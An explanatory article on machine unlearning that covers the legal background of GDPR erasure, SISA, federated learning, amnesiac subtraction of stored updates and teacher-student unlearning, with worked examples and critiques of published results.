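# Machine unlearning without the training data: amnesiac and teacher-student methods, and why they do not carry over to federated learning

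## What unlearning tries to achieve, and who holds the data

Machine unlearning removes the influence of chosen training examples from a trained model without retraining it from scratch. Much of the early work responded to privacy laws that let people ask a company to erase their data, which the company may already have used to train a model. Developers also use unlearning to remove mislabelled, outdated or maliciously planted examples. Two well-known methods are amnesiac unlearning, which subtracts stored training updates from the model, and teacher-student unlearning, which trains the model to respond to the data to be forgotten as a network that never learned from it would. Both need data or records from the original training, which not every developer has. In federated learning, where phones or hospitals train a shared model without handing over their data, the organisation that runs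 the training may have neither.

### Why deleting the record is not enough

A database stores each record in its own place, so deleting the record removes it, but a neural network does not store its training examples separately. The network is a function with many adjustable values, called weights. Training runs small batches of examples through the network and adjusts the weights slightly after each batch to reduce the error. Each example slightly affects a great many weights, and its effects are mixed with those of all the other examples.

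Nobody can simply run training backwards. Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019) point out in *Machine Unlearning* that training is incremental. Every update starts from weights that all earlier updates have shaped, so an example from the first batch affects each later step, including steps that used other people's data. Training is also random. The order of the batches changes between passes through the data, and parallel processors finish in an unpredictable order, so two runs on identical data end with different weights. There is also no efficient way to measure how much a single example contributed to the final weights of a large network.

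Article 17 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) (*Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2016) made this a practical problem. Under this "right to erasure", people can require an organisation to delete their personal data "without undue delay" if, for example, they have withdrawn consent, the organisation no longer needs the data, or it processed the data unlawfully. Exceptions include legal claims, freedom of expression and some research. The article does not mention trained models, so regulators have had to work out whether a model can itself contain personal data.

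The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), the EU body that coordinates national regulators, concluded in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) that a model trained on personal data is not always anonymous. A model counts as anonymous only if the likelihood that someone could extract training individuals' personal data from it, and the likelihood of obtaining such data through ordinary queries, are both insignificant. If a model fails this test, people can exercise their rights against the model as well as the dataset, according to guidance from the French regulator, the CNIL, in *Respect and facilitate the exercise of data subjects’ rights* (2024).

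The CNIL proposes retraining as the remedy, provided the organisation still has the training data and the burden is not disproportionate. An organisation can collect several requests and retrain periodically, but it must normally answer each within one month, or three in complex cases. Whether a person can insist on full retraining is disputed. Graßhoff, Hansen and colleagues (2026), in *Models in the dark*, cite legal scholars who find a basis for such a demand in Article 17, but also the CNIL's view that very high retraining costs can justify a refusal. A later version of the CNIL's guidance, *Ensuring and facilitating the exercise of data subjects’ rights*, adds that an organisation unable to identify the people in its training data need not keep the data just to answer requests. A developer can therefore lawfully have a model but no data to retrain it on.

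### The retrained model as the standard

Research on unlearning divides the training data into a **forget set**, the examples whose influence should be removed, and a **retain set**, all the other examples, whose influence should stay. Researchers judge unlearning against the **retrained model**, which is what the developer would get by training from scratch on the retain set alone.

Because training is random, training on the retain set could produce many different models, some more probable than others. Bourtoule and colleagues therefore define unlearning as successful if training on all the data and then unlearning the forget set produces the same probability distribution of models as training on the retain set alone. Methods that meet this condition perform **exact unlearning**. Verifying this requires examining the procedure rather than the weights of one finished model, because the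 same data can produce different weights and different datasets can produce identical ones.

Retraining from scratch is exact by construction but slow. The best-known faster method is SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated), which Bourtoule and colleagues introduced. The developer splits the training data into shards, trains a model on each one independently, and has all the models vote on each prediction. The developer also divides each shard into slices. The shard's model trains on the first slice, then on the first and second together, and so on, and the developer saves the weights before adding each slice. When a deletion request arrives, the developer finds the shard and slice that contain the example, restores the weights saved just before adding that slice, and retrains only that shard's model from there without the example.

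With S shards of R slices each, the best possible speed-up for a single request is (R + 1)S/2, or 510 times for the 20 shards and 50 slices that Bourtoule and colleagues used. The measured gains were much smaller, because several requests usually affect several shards. Compared with full retraining, SISA was 4.63 times faster for 8 requests on a dataset of shopping records and 2.45 times faster for 18 requests on photographs of house numbers, with a loss of less than two percentage points of accuracy. On ImageNet, a large and varied collection of photographs, it was only 1.36 times faster for 39 requests. Accuracy there fell by 19.45 points, even when a prediction counted as correct if the right label was among the model's top five, because each model had seen too little data to learn well. Starting from models already trained on other data reduced the loss to about two points. SISA also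 has to be in place before training begins, so it cannot be used on a model that has already been trained in the ordinary way.

**Approximate unlearning** relaxes the standard. The developer adjusts the finished model until it is close to a retrained one, which is usually far cheaper. Romandini, Mora and colleagues (2024), in *Federated Unlearning*, give a formal version:

KL( g(wᵤ), g(wᵣ) ) < ε

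wᵤ stands for the weights after unlearning and wᵣ for the weights of the retrained model. The function g is anything an attacker might compute from the weights to look for the forgotten data. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ, and ε is a small tolerance. If the divergence is zero, the two models are indistinguishable and the unlearning is exact. But a developer who wants to avoid retraining has no retrained model to compare with, and Graßhoff and colleagues note that there is no standard way to verify that an approximate method has worked.

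Differential privacy adds random noise during training to limit the influence of any one example, but it is not a substitute for unlearning. Bourtoule and colleagues observe that the limit must stay above zero, because a model that no example influenced would have learned nothing.

One common check is the **membership inference attack**, an attempt to infer from a model's behaviour whether an example was in its training data. Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016), in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, showed that such attacks can work even when the attacker can only query the model. Models tend to respond differently to examples they trained on, often with more confidence, and the researchers trained a second model to recognise the difference. They tested the attack on data that included hospital discharge records, where knowing that someone is in the data reveals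 a hospital stay. Because an attack can both miss members and raise false alarms, Ye, Maddi and colleagues (2021), in *Enhanced Membership Inference Attacks against Machine Learning Models*, measure the share of true members it catches at a given rate of false alarms. After successful unlearning, an attack should do no better on the forget set than it would against a retrained model. Failure to detect an example is limited evidence that the model has forgotten it, since a better attack might succeed.

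### What an unlearning algorithm may be given

Unlearning methods differ most in what they need besides the trained model. The table sets out the main possibilities.

| Available besides the model | Who might be in this position | What it allows |
|---|---|---|
| All the data | A developer that kept its full training set | Retraining, or any cheaper method |
| The forget set and part of the retain set | A developer that kept only a sample | Changing the model on the forget set while using the sample to protect the rest |
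| The forget set only | A developer that deleted its data and gets the record back from the person who wants it forgotten | Changing the model on the forget set, with no other real examples to limit the damage |
| Nothing (the model only) | A company running a model that another company trained | Changes based on the weights, or on artificial data |
| A stored record of training | A developer that saved weights or updates as it trained | Going back to an earlier state, or subtracting past steps |

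An unlearning method can combine a stored record with any of the other inputs. SISA, for instance, needs both the saved weights and the remaining data of the affected shard. It is common to have only the model, because models often pass from the company that trained them to others that distribute, adapt or host them. Graßhoff and colleagues point out that a person may well send an erasure request to one of these later companies, which never had the training data.

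### Federated learning

Federated learning separates the data from the developer on purpose. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, proposed it at Google as a way to train on what people type and photograph without collecting it. The participants, called clients, keep their data. A central server coordinates the training, which proceeds in rounds:

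1. The server picks a random group of clients and sends them the current weights.
2. Each client trains the model on its own data for a few passes.
3. Each client sends back its client update, the difference between its new weights and the ones it received.
4. The server averages the updates, giving more weight to clients with more data, and adds the result to the current weights.

This procedure is federated averaging, and *Federated Learning in Practice* (2024) ranks it and its variants among the most popular algorithms in real use. As a formula:

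wₜ₊₁ = wₜ + Σₖ (nₖ / n) Δₖ

The current weights are wₜ and the new ones are wₜ₊₁. Client k has nₖ training examples and sends the update Δₖ, and n is the total number of examples held by the clients in that round. Suppose two clients take part. One has 300 examples and sends an update of +0.4 for a particular weight, and the other has 100 examples and sends −0.8. The server adds 0.75 × 0.4 − 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.1 to that weight. Many other pairs of updates would have given the same 0.1, so the new weight alone is not enough to work out what either client sent.

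In this basic form, the server has the model and every client update, but none of the training examples. A client has its own data, its own update and the model the server sends it, but not the other clients' data or updates. Jeong, Ma and Houmansadr (2024) point out in *SoK*, a survey of federated unlearning, that only the client that wants something forgotten has the raw data to forget. The server could in principle save every update it receives to build a client history, but McMahan and colleagues saw "no reason to store" updates after use and thought they should be ephemeral.

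Updates can reveal a user's private data. *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data* (Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a keyboard model with separate weights for each word in its vocabulary. Those weights change only if the user typed the word, so anyone who reads the update can list the words. The paper's solution is **secure aggregation**, a cryptographic method that lets the server see the sum of the client updates but no single one. Every pair of clients agrees on a random number, which one adds to its update and the other subtracts. If two clients have updates of 5 and 8 and agree on 37, they send 42 and −29, and the server can recover only the total, 13. The real protocol does this for whole vectors of weights, with arithmetic that wraps around at a fixed limit, so each masked update looks like random noise.

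If a phone loses its connection halfway, its masks would remain in the sum, so the clients hold fragments of one another's secrets that let the server reconstruct the missing masks. An extra mask on each update prevents the server from exposing a client's update by falsely claiming that the client dropped out. The protocol still works if up to a third of the clients drop out.

Clients differ widely in how often they take part in training. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (2019) distinguishes cross-silo training, among institutions, from cross-device training, on phones and similar devices. According to *A Field Guide to Federated Optimization* (2021), cross-silo projects can have as few as two clients but more often have dozens or hundreds, while clients in cross-device projects can number well into the millions. A few hospitals or banks can take part in every round and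 are still available when an unlearning request arrives, whereas phones join only when they happen to be charging and on wi-fi.

*Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes, for example, a Japanese language model for Google's Gboard keyboard that was trained for 3,000 rounds over 38 days, with 6,500 phones per round. Of the 35.5 million phones that were available at some point, 8.5 million contributed and 20.5 million never received any work. These figures work out at an average of about 2.3 rounds per contributing phone.

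Gboard has since moved to a design in which phones upload encrypted training data instead of updates. Only approved programs running in sealed server hardware can decrypt the data, and the keys expire after a set time, 30 days in one example from Daly and colleagues. The data no longer stay on the phone, but the company running the system still cannot read them, and the approved programs cannot either once the keys have expired.

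Requests to forget come in three kinds, which Ng, Daluwatta and colleagues (2026), in *Federated Unlearning in Edge Networks*, define by what has to go:

- **Client unlearning** removes everything that one client contributed, for example when a bank leaves a joint fraud-detection project.
- **Class unlearning** removes all examples with a given label, wherever they are, so that the model can no longer recognise that class. Jeong and colleagues mention a case in which attackers have planted manipulated images under the label "9".
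- **Sample unlearning** removes particular examples, such as a photograph uploaded by mistake, and leaves the rest of that client's data in place.

A client's data can still influence a federated model after the client leaves training. In experiments by Romandini and colleagues, models performed markedly better on the data of clients that had taken part, and this advantage faded only very slowly after a client stopped participating.

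The same legal request can call for different kinds of unlearning. On phones, a client is usually one person, so a user who withdraws all consent is asking for client unlearning. That user may have deleted the app, and with it the only readable copy of the forget set. In a network of hospitals, each client is a hospital, so a patient who asks to be erased is asking for sample unlearning, and the hospital can still look up the forget set.

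## Amnesiac unlearning: subtracting stored training updates

A trained network's weights are its starting weights plus all the changes made during training. A developer who saved every change can later subtract the ones that involved the forget set. *Amnesiac Machine Learning* (Graves, Nagisetty and Ganesh, 2020) proposed this method, called **amnesiac unlearning**. The subtraction is quick and needs no training data, but it requires storing a very large record of updates, and the result is generally not the model that retraining would have produced.

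### How the method works

Training normally goes through the whole dataset, batch by batch, several times. Each pass is called an epoch. Amnesiac unlearning adds some bookkeeping to this process and one calculation at the end:

1. During training, the developer records which examples were in which batch.
2. After each batch, the developer saves the update, meaning the amount by which each weight changed.
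3. When a deletion request arrives, the developer looks up every batch that contained the example. There is normally one per epoch.
4. The developer subtracts the saved updates of those batches from the final weights.
5. If the model has become noticeably less accurate, the developer fine-tunes it, which here means training it briefly on the retain set.

In symbols:

θ = θ₀ + Σ Δ(e, b), summed over all epochs e and batches b

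θ′ = θ − Σ Δ(e, b), summed only over the batches that contained forget-set examples

The starting weights are θ₀, the trained weights are θ and the weights after unlearning are θ′. The update from batch b in epoch e is Δ(e, b).

The developer needs only the final weights, the log and a way to identify the example in the log, so the method still works if the developer has deleted its training data. Fine-tuning, however, requires the retain set. The log also has to start from the first batch, so the method doesn't work on a model that was trained without one. A developer that knows in advance whose data it might have to delete can save space by storing only the updates from batches containing that data.

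Each saved update combines the contributions of a whole batch, and a single example's share cannot be separated out. If a batch held 64 images, subtracting its update to forget one of them also removes what the model learned from the other 63 in that step. Over ten epochs with newly shuffled batches, up to 630 other images each lose about a tenth of their contribution. If two people ask to be forgotten and their images shared a batch, the developer must subtract that update only once. The developer must also log the updates from any fine-tuning, in case someone in the retain set later asks to be forgotten.

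### Random relabelling, the other method with the same name

In the same paper, Graves and colleagues proposed a second method, **random relabelling**, which they called "unlearning". The developer gives the forget set random wrong labels and continues training, so that the model loses what it had correctly learned about those examples. To forget an entire class, the developer relabels every example in it. To forget particular examples, the developer replaces each one in the dataset with a few wrongly labelled copies. The method needs no log and works on any finished model, but the developer must still have the forget set. Graves and colleagues saw a possible legal risk in keeping data after someone has asked for its deletion, though they thought the month the law allows for answering a request would be enough time for the unlearning.

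Graves, Nagisetty and Ganesh also list the two methods separately in their released code, and call only the subtraction amnesiac. Later papers often use the name for relabelling. In *Can Bad Teaching Induce Forgetting?*, which introduced the incompetent teacher, Chundawat, Tarun and colleagues compare their method with "Amnesiac learning", which they describe as fine-tuning with random labels on the forget set. They chose it because it works on an already trained model and puts no constraints on the original training, which is true of relabelling but not of subtraction. In *Fast Machine Unlearning Without Retraining Through Selective Synaptic Dampening*, Foster, Schoepf and Brintrup (2023) state that Graves and colleagues have two methods, and that they themselves use "amnesiac" for the one that a developer can apply after training.

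This matters when reading the results. In one test by Chundawat and colleagues, on brain activity recordings from epilepsy patients, a retrained model classified 70% of the forget set correctly and the "Amnesiac" model only 30%. They conclude that the amnesiac method does too much damage, but the experiment provides no evidence about subtracting updates.

Gogineni and Nadimi (2025), in *Efficient Knowledge Deletion from Trained Models Through Layer-wise Partial Machine Unlearning*, avoid the problem by calling relabelling "label-flipping" and keeping "amnesiac" for subtraction. They also found that relabelling can harm classes that should be kept, because some of the wrong labels it assigns belong to those classes. After they used it to make a network forget the digit 3 in photographs of house numbers, the network recognised only 29% of the 5s. Restricting each relabelling step to part of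 the weights in each layer raised this to 71%.

### Why subtraction does not give the retrained model

Graves and colleagues acknowledge that subtracting an update gives a different result from retraining, because each update depends on the ones before it. If a developer subtracts the second of three updates, the third still reflects the second batch.

A model with a single weight θ shows how large the difference can be. Each batch is one number x, and the loss (the error that training reduces) is ½(θ − x)². With a step size of 0.5, each update moves the weight halfway towards x. The weight starts at 0, and the batches are 4, 10 and 2.

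| Batch | Weight before | Update | Weight after |
|---|---|---|---|
| x = 4 | 0 | +2 | 2 |
| x = 10 | 2 | +4 | 6 |
| x = 2 | 6 | −2 | 4 |

Training ends with the weight at 4. To forget the 10, amnesiac unlearning subtracts the saved update of +4, which leaves the weight at 0. Retraining on only 4 and 2 moves the weight from 0 to the correct value of 2, where it stays because the last batch is also 2. Subtraction therefore changes the weight from 2 too high to 2 too low.

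This happened because the last step had already undone half of the update. The 10 had pushed the weight up to 6, and the last batch pulled it back by 2. Without the 10, the last batch would not have moved the weight at all. Only +2 of the update was left in the final weight, but the log still contained the full +4. In this example, every further batch halves what remains. After ten more batches, the 10 would account for only about 0.002 of the final weight, and amnesiac unlearning would still subtract 4. The same thing can happen when a server subtracts a client's updates from a federated model.

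In a real network, later training can shrink the effect of an early update in some directions and amplify it in others. *Unrolling SGD* (Thudi, Deza and colleagues, 2021) analysed this for stochastic gradient descent, the standard form of batch-by-batch training, by expanding the whole sequence of steps into two sums. The first contains what each batch would have contributed if the model had still been at its starting weights. This sum does not depend on the order of the batches, and a single example is easy to remove from it. The second contains the effects of earlier steps on later ones, and removing an example from it takes a lot of computation. If every batch holds a single example, just computing the affected terms takes about as much computation as training did. Subtraction would be exact if the second sum were zero, but that would require the slope of the loss to be the same at all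 weights, which is not true of neural networks.

From this analysis Thudi and colleagues derived an estimate of how far an unlearned model will be from a retrained one:

e = ½ η² σ (t − 1) ‖θₜ − θ₀‖

Here η is the step size, t is the number of steps and σ measures how sharply the loss curves. The last term is the distance between the starting and final weights. The estimate was designed for a simpler unlearning method, but it also worked well for amnesiac unlearning. Across 104 training set-ups, its correlation with the actual distance between the unlearned and retrained weights was 0.91 on CIFAR-10 and 0.81 on CIFAR-100, two standard collections of small colour photographs with 10 and 100 classes. Amnesiac unlearning should therefore come closest to retraining when training was short and changed the weights little.

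Thudi and colleagues used plain gradient descent, without momentum or the Adam optimiser. Momentum and Adam both base each update partly on a running average of earlier ones, so an example also affects the updates from later batches that did not contain it. A log of which examples were in each batch does not record this effect. Subtracting only the updates from batches that contained the example would leave that part of its influence in the model.

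### What the experiments found

Graves and colleagues tested both of their methods on ResNet-18, an 18-layer image-recognition network, using the CIFAR-100 dataset and the MNIST dataset of handwritten digits. They compared these methods with what they called naive retraining, in which they removed the forget set and continued training the same network on the remaining data. Despite its name, this does not produce the retrained model defined in the previous section, because the network starts from weights already trained on the forget set.

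The membership inference attack on CIFAR-100 used 16 "shadow" models, trained to show how a network responds to examples it has and has not seen. The attack's success was measured by recall, the share of the targeted training examples that it correctly identified as training examples.

| Stage | Naive retraining | Random relabelling | Amnesiac unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.975 | 0.975 | 0.975 |
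| After subtraction, before further training | 0.975 | 0.975 | 0 |
| After 1 epoch of further training | 0.092 | 0 | 0 |
| After 2 epochs | 0.059 | 0 | 0 |
| After 3 epochs | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The exact decimals are consistent with a set of 119 examples, of which the attack detected 116 before unlearning and 11 after one epoch of naive retraining. It detected none after the subtraction.

Accuracy on the forget set followed a similar pattern. After ten epochs of naive retraining on CIFAR-100, the network still classified about 40% of the forget set correctly. Random relabelling brought this close to zero after five epochs, and amnesiac unlearning did so immediately. However, subtracting the updates from about 6% of all the batches also made the network worse on other data, and it needed a short period of fine-tuning on the retained data to recover. In a separate test, averaged over ten runs, accuracy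 stayed close to its original level when Graves and colleagues removed up to about 1% of the batches, and dropped quickly beyond that.

Graves and colleagues also tried model inversion, an attack that starts from a nearly blank image and adjusts it until the network confidently assigns it to a chosen class. The resulting image can show what the network has learned about that class. Before unlearning, the attack on the digit 3 in MNIST produced a recognisable 3. After amnesiac unlearning, the images were dark and jumbled but still hinted at the shape, and they became almost unrecognisable only after about five epochs of further training. Random relabelling removed the shape almost at once. The researchers judged the images by eye because they had no good numerical measure. They recommend amnesiac unlearning for a few examples and relabelling for larger amounts of data.

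As Graves and colleagues point out, none of these tests measures how much information about the forget set remains in the weights. They also did not compare the result with a model trained from scratch on the retain set. Such a model might not show a recall of zero, because membership attacks usually flag some examples that a model has never seen. They also report recall only for the examples they wanted to remove. Subtracting whole updates makes the network worse in general, so the attack could also find no members because the network has become less confident about everything.

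Thudi and colleagues tested whether a low attack score means that the weights are close to those of a retrained model. They produced 27 sets of three networks (an original, a retrained version and an amnesiac-unlearned version), varying the training settings between sets. For each set, they estimated how likely an attacker would be to think that the example had been in the training data, and measured the distance between the unlearned and retrained weights. These two quantities had a correlation of −0.29 on CIFAR-10 and −0.02 on CIFAR-100. An attacker can therefore fail to detect that an example was in the training data even when the weights are still far from the retrained ones.

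Distance between weights is also an imperfect measure. Thudi and colleagues note that reordering a network's neurons changes its weights but not its outputs. Neither measure shows whether the forgetting will last. *Source-Free Class Relearning* (2026) describes an attack that can bring back classes a model had apparently forgotten.

### How much storage it takes, and how many batches a request affects

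Graves and colleagues accept that the log can be large, but argue that storing it usually costs less than retraining. If the batches in their CIFAR-100 experiment hold 64 images each, the 50,000 training images make about 782 batches per epoch. ResNet-18 has about 11.2 million weights, so at four bytes per weight each update takes up 45 MB, as much as the model itself. One epoch produces about 35 GB of updates, and ten epochs about 350 GB. Training a network of this size for ten epochs takes only minutes on a modern graphics processor, so a developer that still has the data would probably do better to retrain. The log is more useful if the data are gone, but the developer then cannot fine-tune the model, and can remove only a few batches without harming it too much.

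Even a small forget set can affect many batches, because shuffling scatters the examples. With 782 batches per epoch, the expected share of batches containing at least one of k randomly placed examples is 1 − (1 − 1/782)ᵏ.

| Examples to forget | Share of batches affected |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.13% |
| 8 | 1% |
| 48 | 6% |
| 100 | 12% |
| 500 (a whole CIFAR-100 class) | 47% |

Under this assumption, forgetting eight scattered images requires subtracting 1% of the updates, the level at which accuracy began to fall. Forgetting a hundred images, only 0.2% of the dataset, requires subtracting about 12%.

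Smaller batches would help but would need more storage. With 8 images per batch, 100 scattered examples would affect only 1.6% of the batches, but the log for ten epochs would grow to about 2.8 TB. Larger batches have the opposite effect. *On the Limits of Observability for Evaluating Coverage in Machine Unlearning* (2026) includes the extreme case, in which each of 800 updates used the entire dataset. Every update therefore involved the record to be forgotten, and subtracting them all returned the model to its untrained starting weights.

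### Storing only part of each update

Gogineni and Nadimi's partial amnesiac unlearning needs less storage and does less damage to the model. The developer applies each batch's full update during training, then sets a large share of the update's entries to zero and saves only the rest. When a request arrives, the developer subtracts these reduced updates, so the model keeps most of what it learned from the affected batches.

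Gogineni and Nadimi discard up to about 90% of the entries in a network's early layers, because these layers detect general features, such as edges, that all classes use. They discard only 40–50% in the last layers, which decide between classes. Keeping a random selection of entries worked better than keeping the largest. The large entries tend to matter most for the retained classes as well, so subtracting them does more harm.

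On average this reduced storage by 75%, which would bring the 350 GB in the example above down to about 88 GB. The table gives some of the accuracies on the retained classes after one class was removed, without fine-tuning. Accuracy on the removed class was zero in every case.

| Dataset and network | Retrained model | Amnesiac unlearning | Partial amnesiac unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST), ResNet-9 | 99.24% | 74.81% | 98.62% |
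| Photographs (CIFAR-10), ResNet-18 | 73.61% | 13.64% | 73.72% |
| House numbers (SVHN), VGG-19 | 93.72% | 22.29% | 90.12% |
| CT scans of organs (OrganAMNIST), AlexNet | 87.71% | 40.73% | 81.30% |

The partial method comes close to retraining in most of these tests and falls about six points short on the CT scans with AlexNet. But the comparison puts the original method at a disadvantage. Graves and colleagues had recommended it for small numbers of examples, followed by fine-tuning if necessary, whereas Gogineni and Nadimi used it to remove a whole class without fine-tuning. With randomly shuffled batches of 128, the size they used, practically every batch would contain examples of a class that makes up a tenth of the data. They do not report what share of the batches was affected.

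There is also less evidence that the partial method removes the data's influence. It leaves about three quarters of the entries of each affected update in the model. Gogineni and Nadimi chose how much of each update to discard by checking that accuracy on the removed class was still zero, and found that the model kept some ability to recognise the class if they discarded more. Zero accuracy is the right target for a whole class, since a retrained model would never have seen its label. But a retrained model would classify many individual removed examples correctly because it has learned from similar ones, so zero accuracy would be the wrong target for them. Gogineni and Nadimi tested removal only on whole classes. They describe membership inference as a key measure in their introduction, but they report only accuracies and maps of which parts of an image the network relies on.

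In these tests, the partial method did not need the retain set for fine-tuning. It still needs a log from the start of training, with an entry for every batch that might contain data to be forgotten.

### Other ways to use a record of training

A developer can avoid both the huge log and the error in subtraction by recording how to repeat the training instead of what each step changed. *Unlearning at Scale* (Abdullah X, 2025) stores the order of the examples, the random seeds and the learning rates, along with occasional checkpoints, which are copies of the model and the optimiser's state. To forget some examples, the developer returns to the last checkpoint before any of them appeared and repeats the training from there with their contributions set to zero. The record for each small batch takes 32 bytes plus a list of its examples, while a full update for the largest model in the experiments,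 with 2.8 billion weights, would take about 11 GB at four bytes per weight.

In a test that removed a random 5% of the examples, that model's weights were bit-for-bit identical to those from a separate run without the deleted data. An exact match requires the same software and hardware settings as the original run. The method also needs the retained data, and it saves little work when the forget set is scattered. If 100 examples are spread randomly over a single pass through the data, the first will appear on average about 1% of the way in, so the developer has to repeat the remaining 99%.

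Rezaei, Saberi and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Past*, use a single checkpoint from before the model saw the forget set. They train that checkpoint on the forget set alone, measure how its weights change, and subtract a multiple α of this change from the final model's weights. The developer needs the forget set but no log of updates, and many developers already save checkpoints. The change comes only from the forget set, whereas a stored update also reflects other examples in the same batch. In their experiments on language models, the method could still work when the checkpoint was saved hundreds of billions of tokens (words or pieces of words) before the model saw the forget set, although closer checkpoints gave better results.

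The multiple α can also correct for what later training has already undone. In the one-weight example, the checkpoint before the 10 has a weight of 2, and training it on the 10 adds 4. Subtracting half of that from the final weight of 4 gives 2, the retrained value. But finding the right multiple here required comparing the result with the retrained model. A developer using the method to avoid retraining would have to choose α some other way.

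## Teacher-student unlearning: copying an ignorant teacher on the data to forget

**Teacher-student unlearning** trains a copy of the model, called the student, to match the outputs of one network on the forget set and of another on the retain set. Amnesiac unlearning changes the weights directly and requires a log going back to the first training batch, but this method needs no log and so works on any finished model. The developer does need the forget set and, in practice, a sizeable part of the retain set.

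### Knowledge distillation

Teacher-student unlearning is based on knowledge distillation, which Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) described in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* as a way to transfer what a large network has learned to a smaller one. Ordinary training uses each image's correct label as the target, while distillation uses the probabilities that an already trained network, the teacher, assigns to all the possible labels. These probabilities contain more information than the correct label alone. For example, a teacher may give a picture of a BMW a tiny probability of being a garbage truck, but one many times higher than its probability of being a carrot.

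A student can learn from its teacher about things that are missing from the student's own training data. Hinton and colleagues removed every 3 from the handwritten digits they used for distillation. The student still recognised about 87% of the 3s in the test set, and 98.6% after they adjusted a single value that had made the label 3 too unlikely. It had learned what a 3 looks like from the probabilities the teacher assigned to that label on images of other digits, such as a 2 that slightly resembles a 3. If the teacher learned from the forget set, leaving that set out of the distillation data may therefore not stop the student from learning what it contains.

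### The incompetent teacher

Chundawat and colleagues turned distillation into an unlearning method by adding a teacher that knows nothing. They use three networks:

- The **competent teacher** is the original model, trained on all the data.
- The **incompetent teacher** is a network with random weights that has had no training.
- The **student** starts as an exact copy of the original model, and is the only one of the three whose weights change.

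The student learns to match the incompetent teacher on the forget set and the competent teacher on the retain set. The loss for an example x is:

L(x) = (1 − u) · KL( C(x) ‖ S(x) ) + u · KL( I(x) ‖ S(x) )

C(x), I(x) and S(x) are the class probabilities that the competent teacher, incompetent teacher and student output for x. The marker u is 1 for examples in the forget set and 0 for those in the retain set, so only one of the two terms applies to each example. For probabilities p and q, the KL divergence is the sum of pᵢ ln(pᵢ/qᵢ) over all classes i.

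Suppose a model sorts photographs into cats, dogs and horses, and the developer wants it to forget one photograph of a cat. The probabilities below are invented and listed in the order cat, dog, horse.

| Photograph | Target | Student | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat to forget, at the start | 0.30, 0.36, 0.34 (incompetent teacher) | 0.90, 0.07, 0.03 | 1.09 |
| The same cat, after some training | 0.30, 0.36, 0.34 | 0.40, 0.32, 0.28 | 0.02 |
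| Dog to keep, at the start | 0.05, 0.90, 0.05 (competent teacher) | 0.05, 0.90, 0.05 | 0 |
| The same dog, after some training | 0.05, 0.90, 0.05 | 0.15, 0.70, 0.15 | 0.12 |

The first loss is 0.30 ln(0.30/0.90) + 0.36 ln(0.36/0.07) + 0.34 ln(0.34/0.03), or −0.33 + 0.59 + 0.83. To reduce it, training lowers the student's score for "cat" and raises the other two. The dog photograph has no effect at first, because the student still gives exactly the original model's answer. But the student uses the same weights for both photographs, so forgetting the cat also disturbs its answer for the dog. The loss for the dog then rises above zero, and training to reduce it moves that answer back toward the original model's, a correction that would be missing without retain-set examples.

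The loss does not use the correct labels, so the retain-set examples can be unlabelled. In their main experiments, Chundawat and colleagues trained for one epoch on the whole forget set and 30% of the retain set. For forgetting one of the 100 classes in CIFAR-100, this came to 500 images from the forget set and 14,850 from the retain set. The method was about 70 times faster than retraining and more than twice as fast as random relabelling. In federated learning, both sets of images would be on the clients' devices, so the teachers would have to run there too.

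### What the first experiments found

Chundawat and colleagues made the task harder by merging the 100 classes of CIFAR-100 into 20 groups of five. The network learned only the group labels, such as "people" for babies, boys, girls, men and women. They then removed one of the five classes in a group. The table gives their results for ResNet-18. The attack score is the output of a membership inference attack on the forget set, where 1 means the images look like training data.

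| Images to forget | Accuracy: original | Accuracy: retrained | Accuracy: unlearned | Attack score: original | Attack score: retrained | Attack score: unlearned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rockets | 82% | 3% | 2% | 0.98 | 0.52 | 0.00 |
| Mushrooms | 78% | 4% | 1% | 0.99 | 0.41 | 0.00 |
| Lamps | 77% | 14% | 5% | 0.98 | 0.43 | 0.01 |
| Babies | 93% | 82% | 77% | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.58 |
| Sea | 97% | 83% | 84% | 0.99 | 0.88 | 0.42 |

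A retrained model still labels most babies as people, because they resemble the people in its training data, but nothing in that data leads it to group rockets with the other vehicles. The unlearned model's accuracy follows this pattern fairly closely, and fell by only about one percentage point on the retain set. A vision transformer, a newer type of image network, forgot less completely and still classified 17% of the rockets correctly, compared with 9% for the retrained model.

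The incompetent teacher can be a simple program instead of a large network. When Chundawat and colleagues used a program that produced nearly equal probabilities plus some noise, a ResNet-34 network's accuracy on rockets fell from 88% to 5%, close to the retrained model's 4%. A random teacher is less suitable for removing a whole class, because it still gives that class its share of the probability. On CIFAR-10, the unlearned model kept 4% accuracy on a removed class, compared with 0% for the retrained model.

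A barely trained teacher can avoid this. After two epochs on half the retain set, the teacher had learned something about the other classes but nothing about the removed one, and the student's accuracy on that class fell to zero. With the merged classes, a teacher trained for one epoch brought the student's outputs closer to the retrained model's for rockets but further from them for mushrooms. Training the teacher also made the method slower, so it was about 20 times faster than retraining instead of 70. *Forgetting Has Neighbors* (2026) describes a related method that can approximate retraining with a moderately trained teacher. Its results changed little as the teacher's accuracy on its own training examples ranged from 30% to 99%.

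### Why an attack score can be too low

Chundawat and colleagues treat lower attack scores as better and present the fall from 0.98 to 0.00 on rockets as a success. But the retrained model, which never saw those rockets, scores 0.52. An attacker can learn what scores to expect by trying the attack on ordinary unseen images. If a group of images then scores 0.00, the attacker can tell that someone has treated them specially, most likely because they were in the training data and the developer had to remove them. This may reveal only that a class was deleted if the forget set is a whole class, but it could reveal whose data it was if the set is one person's photographs.

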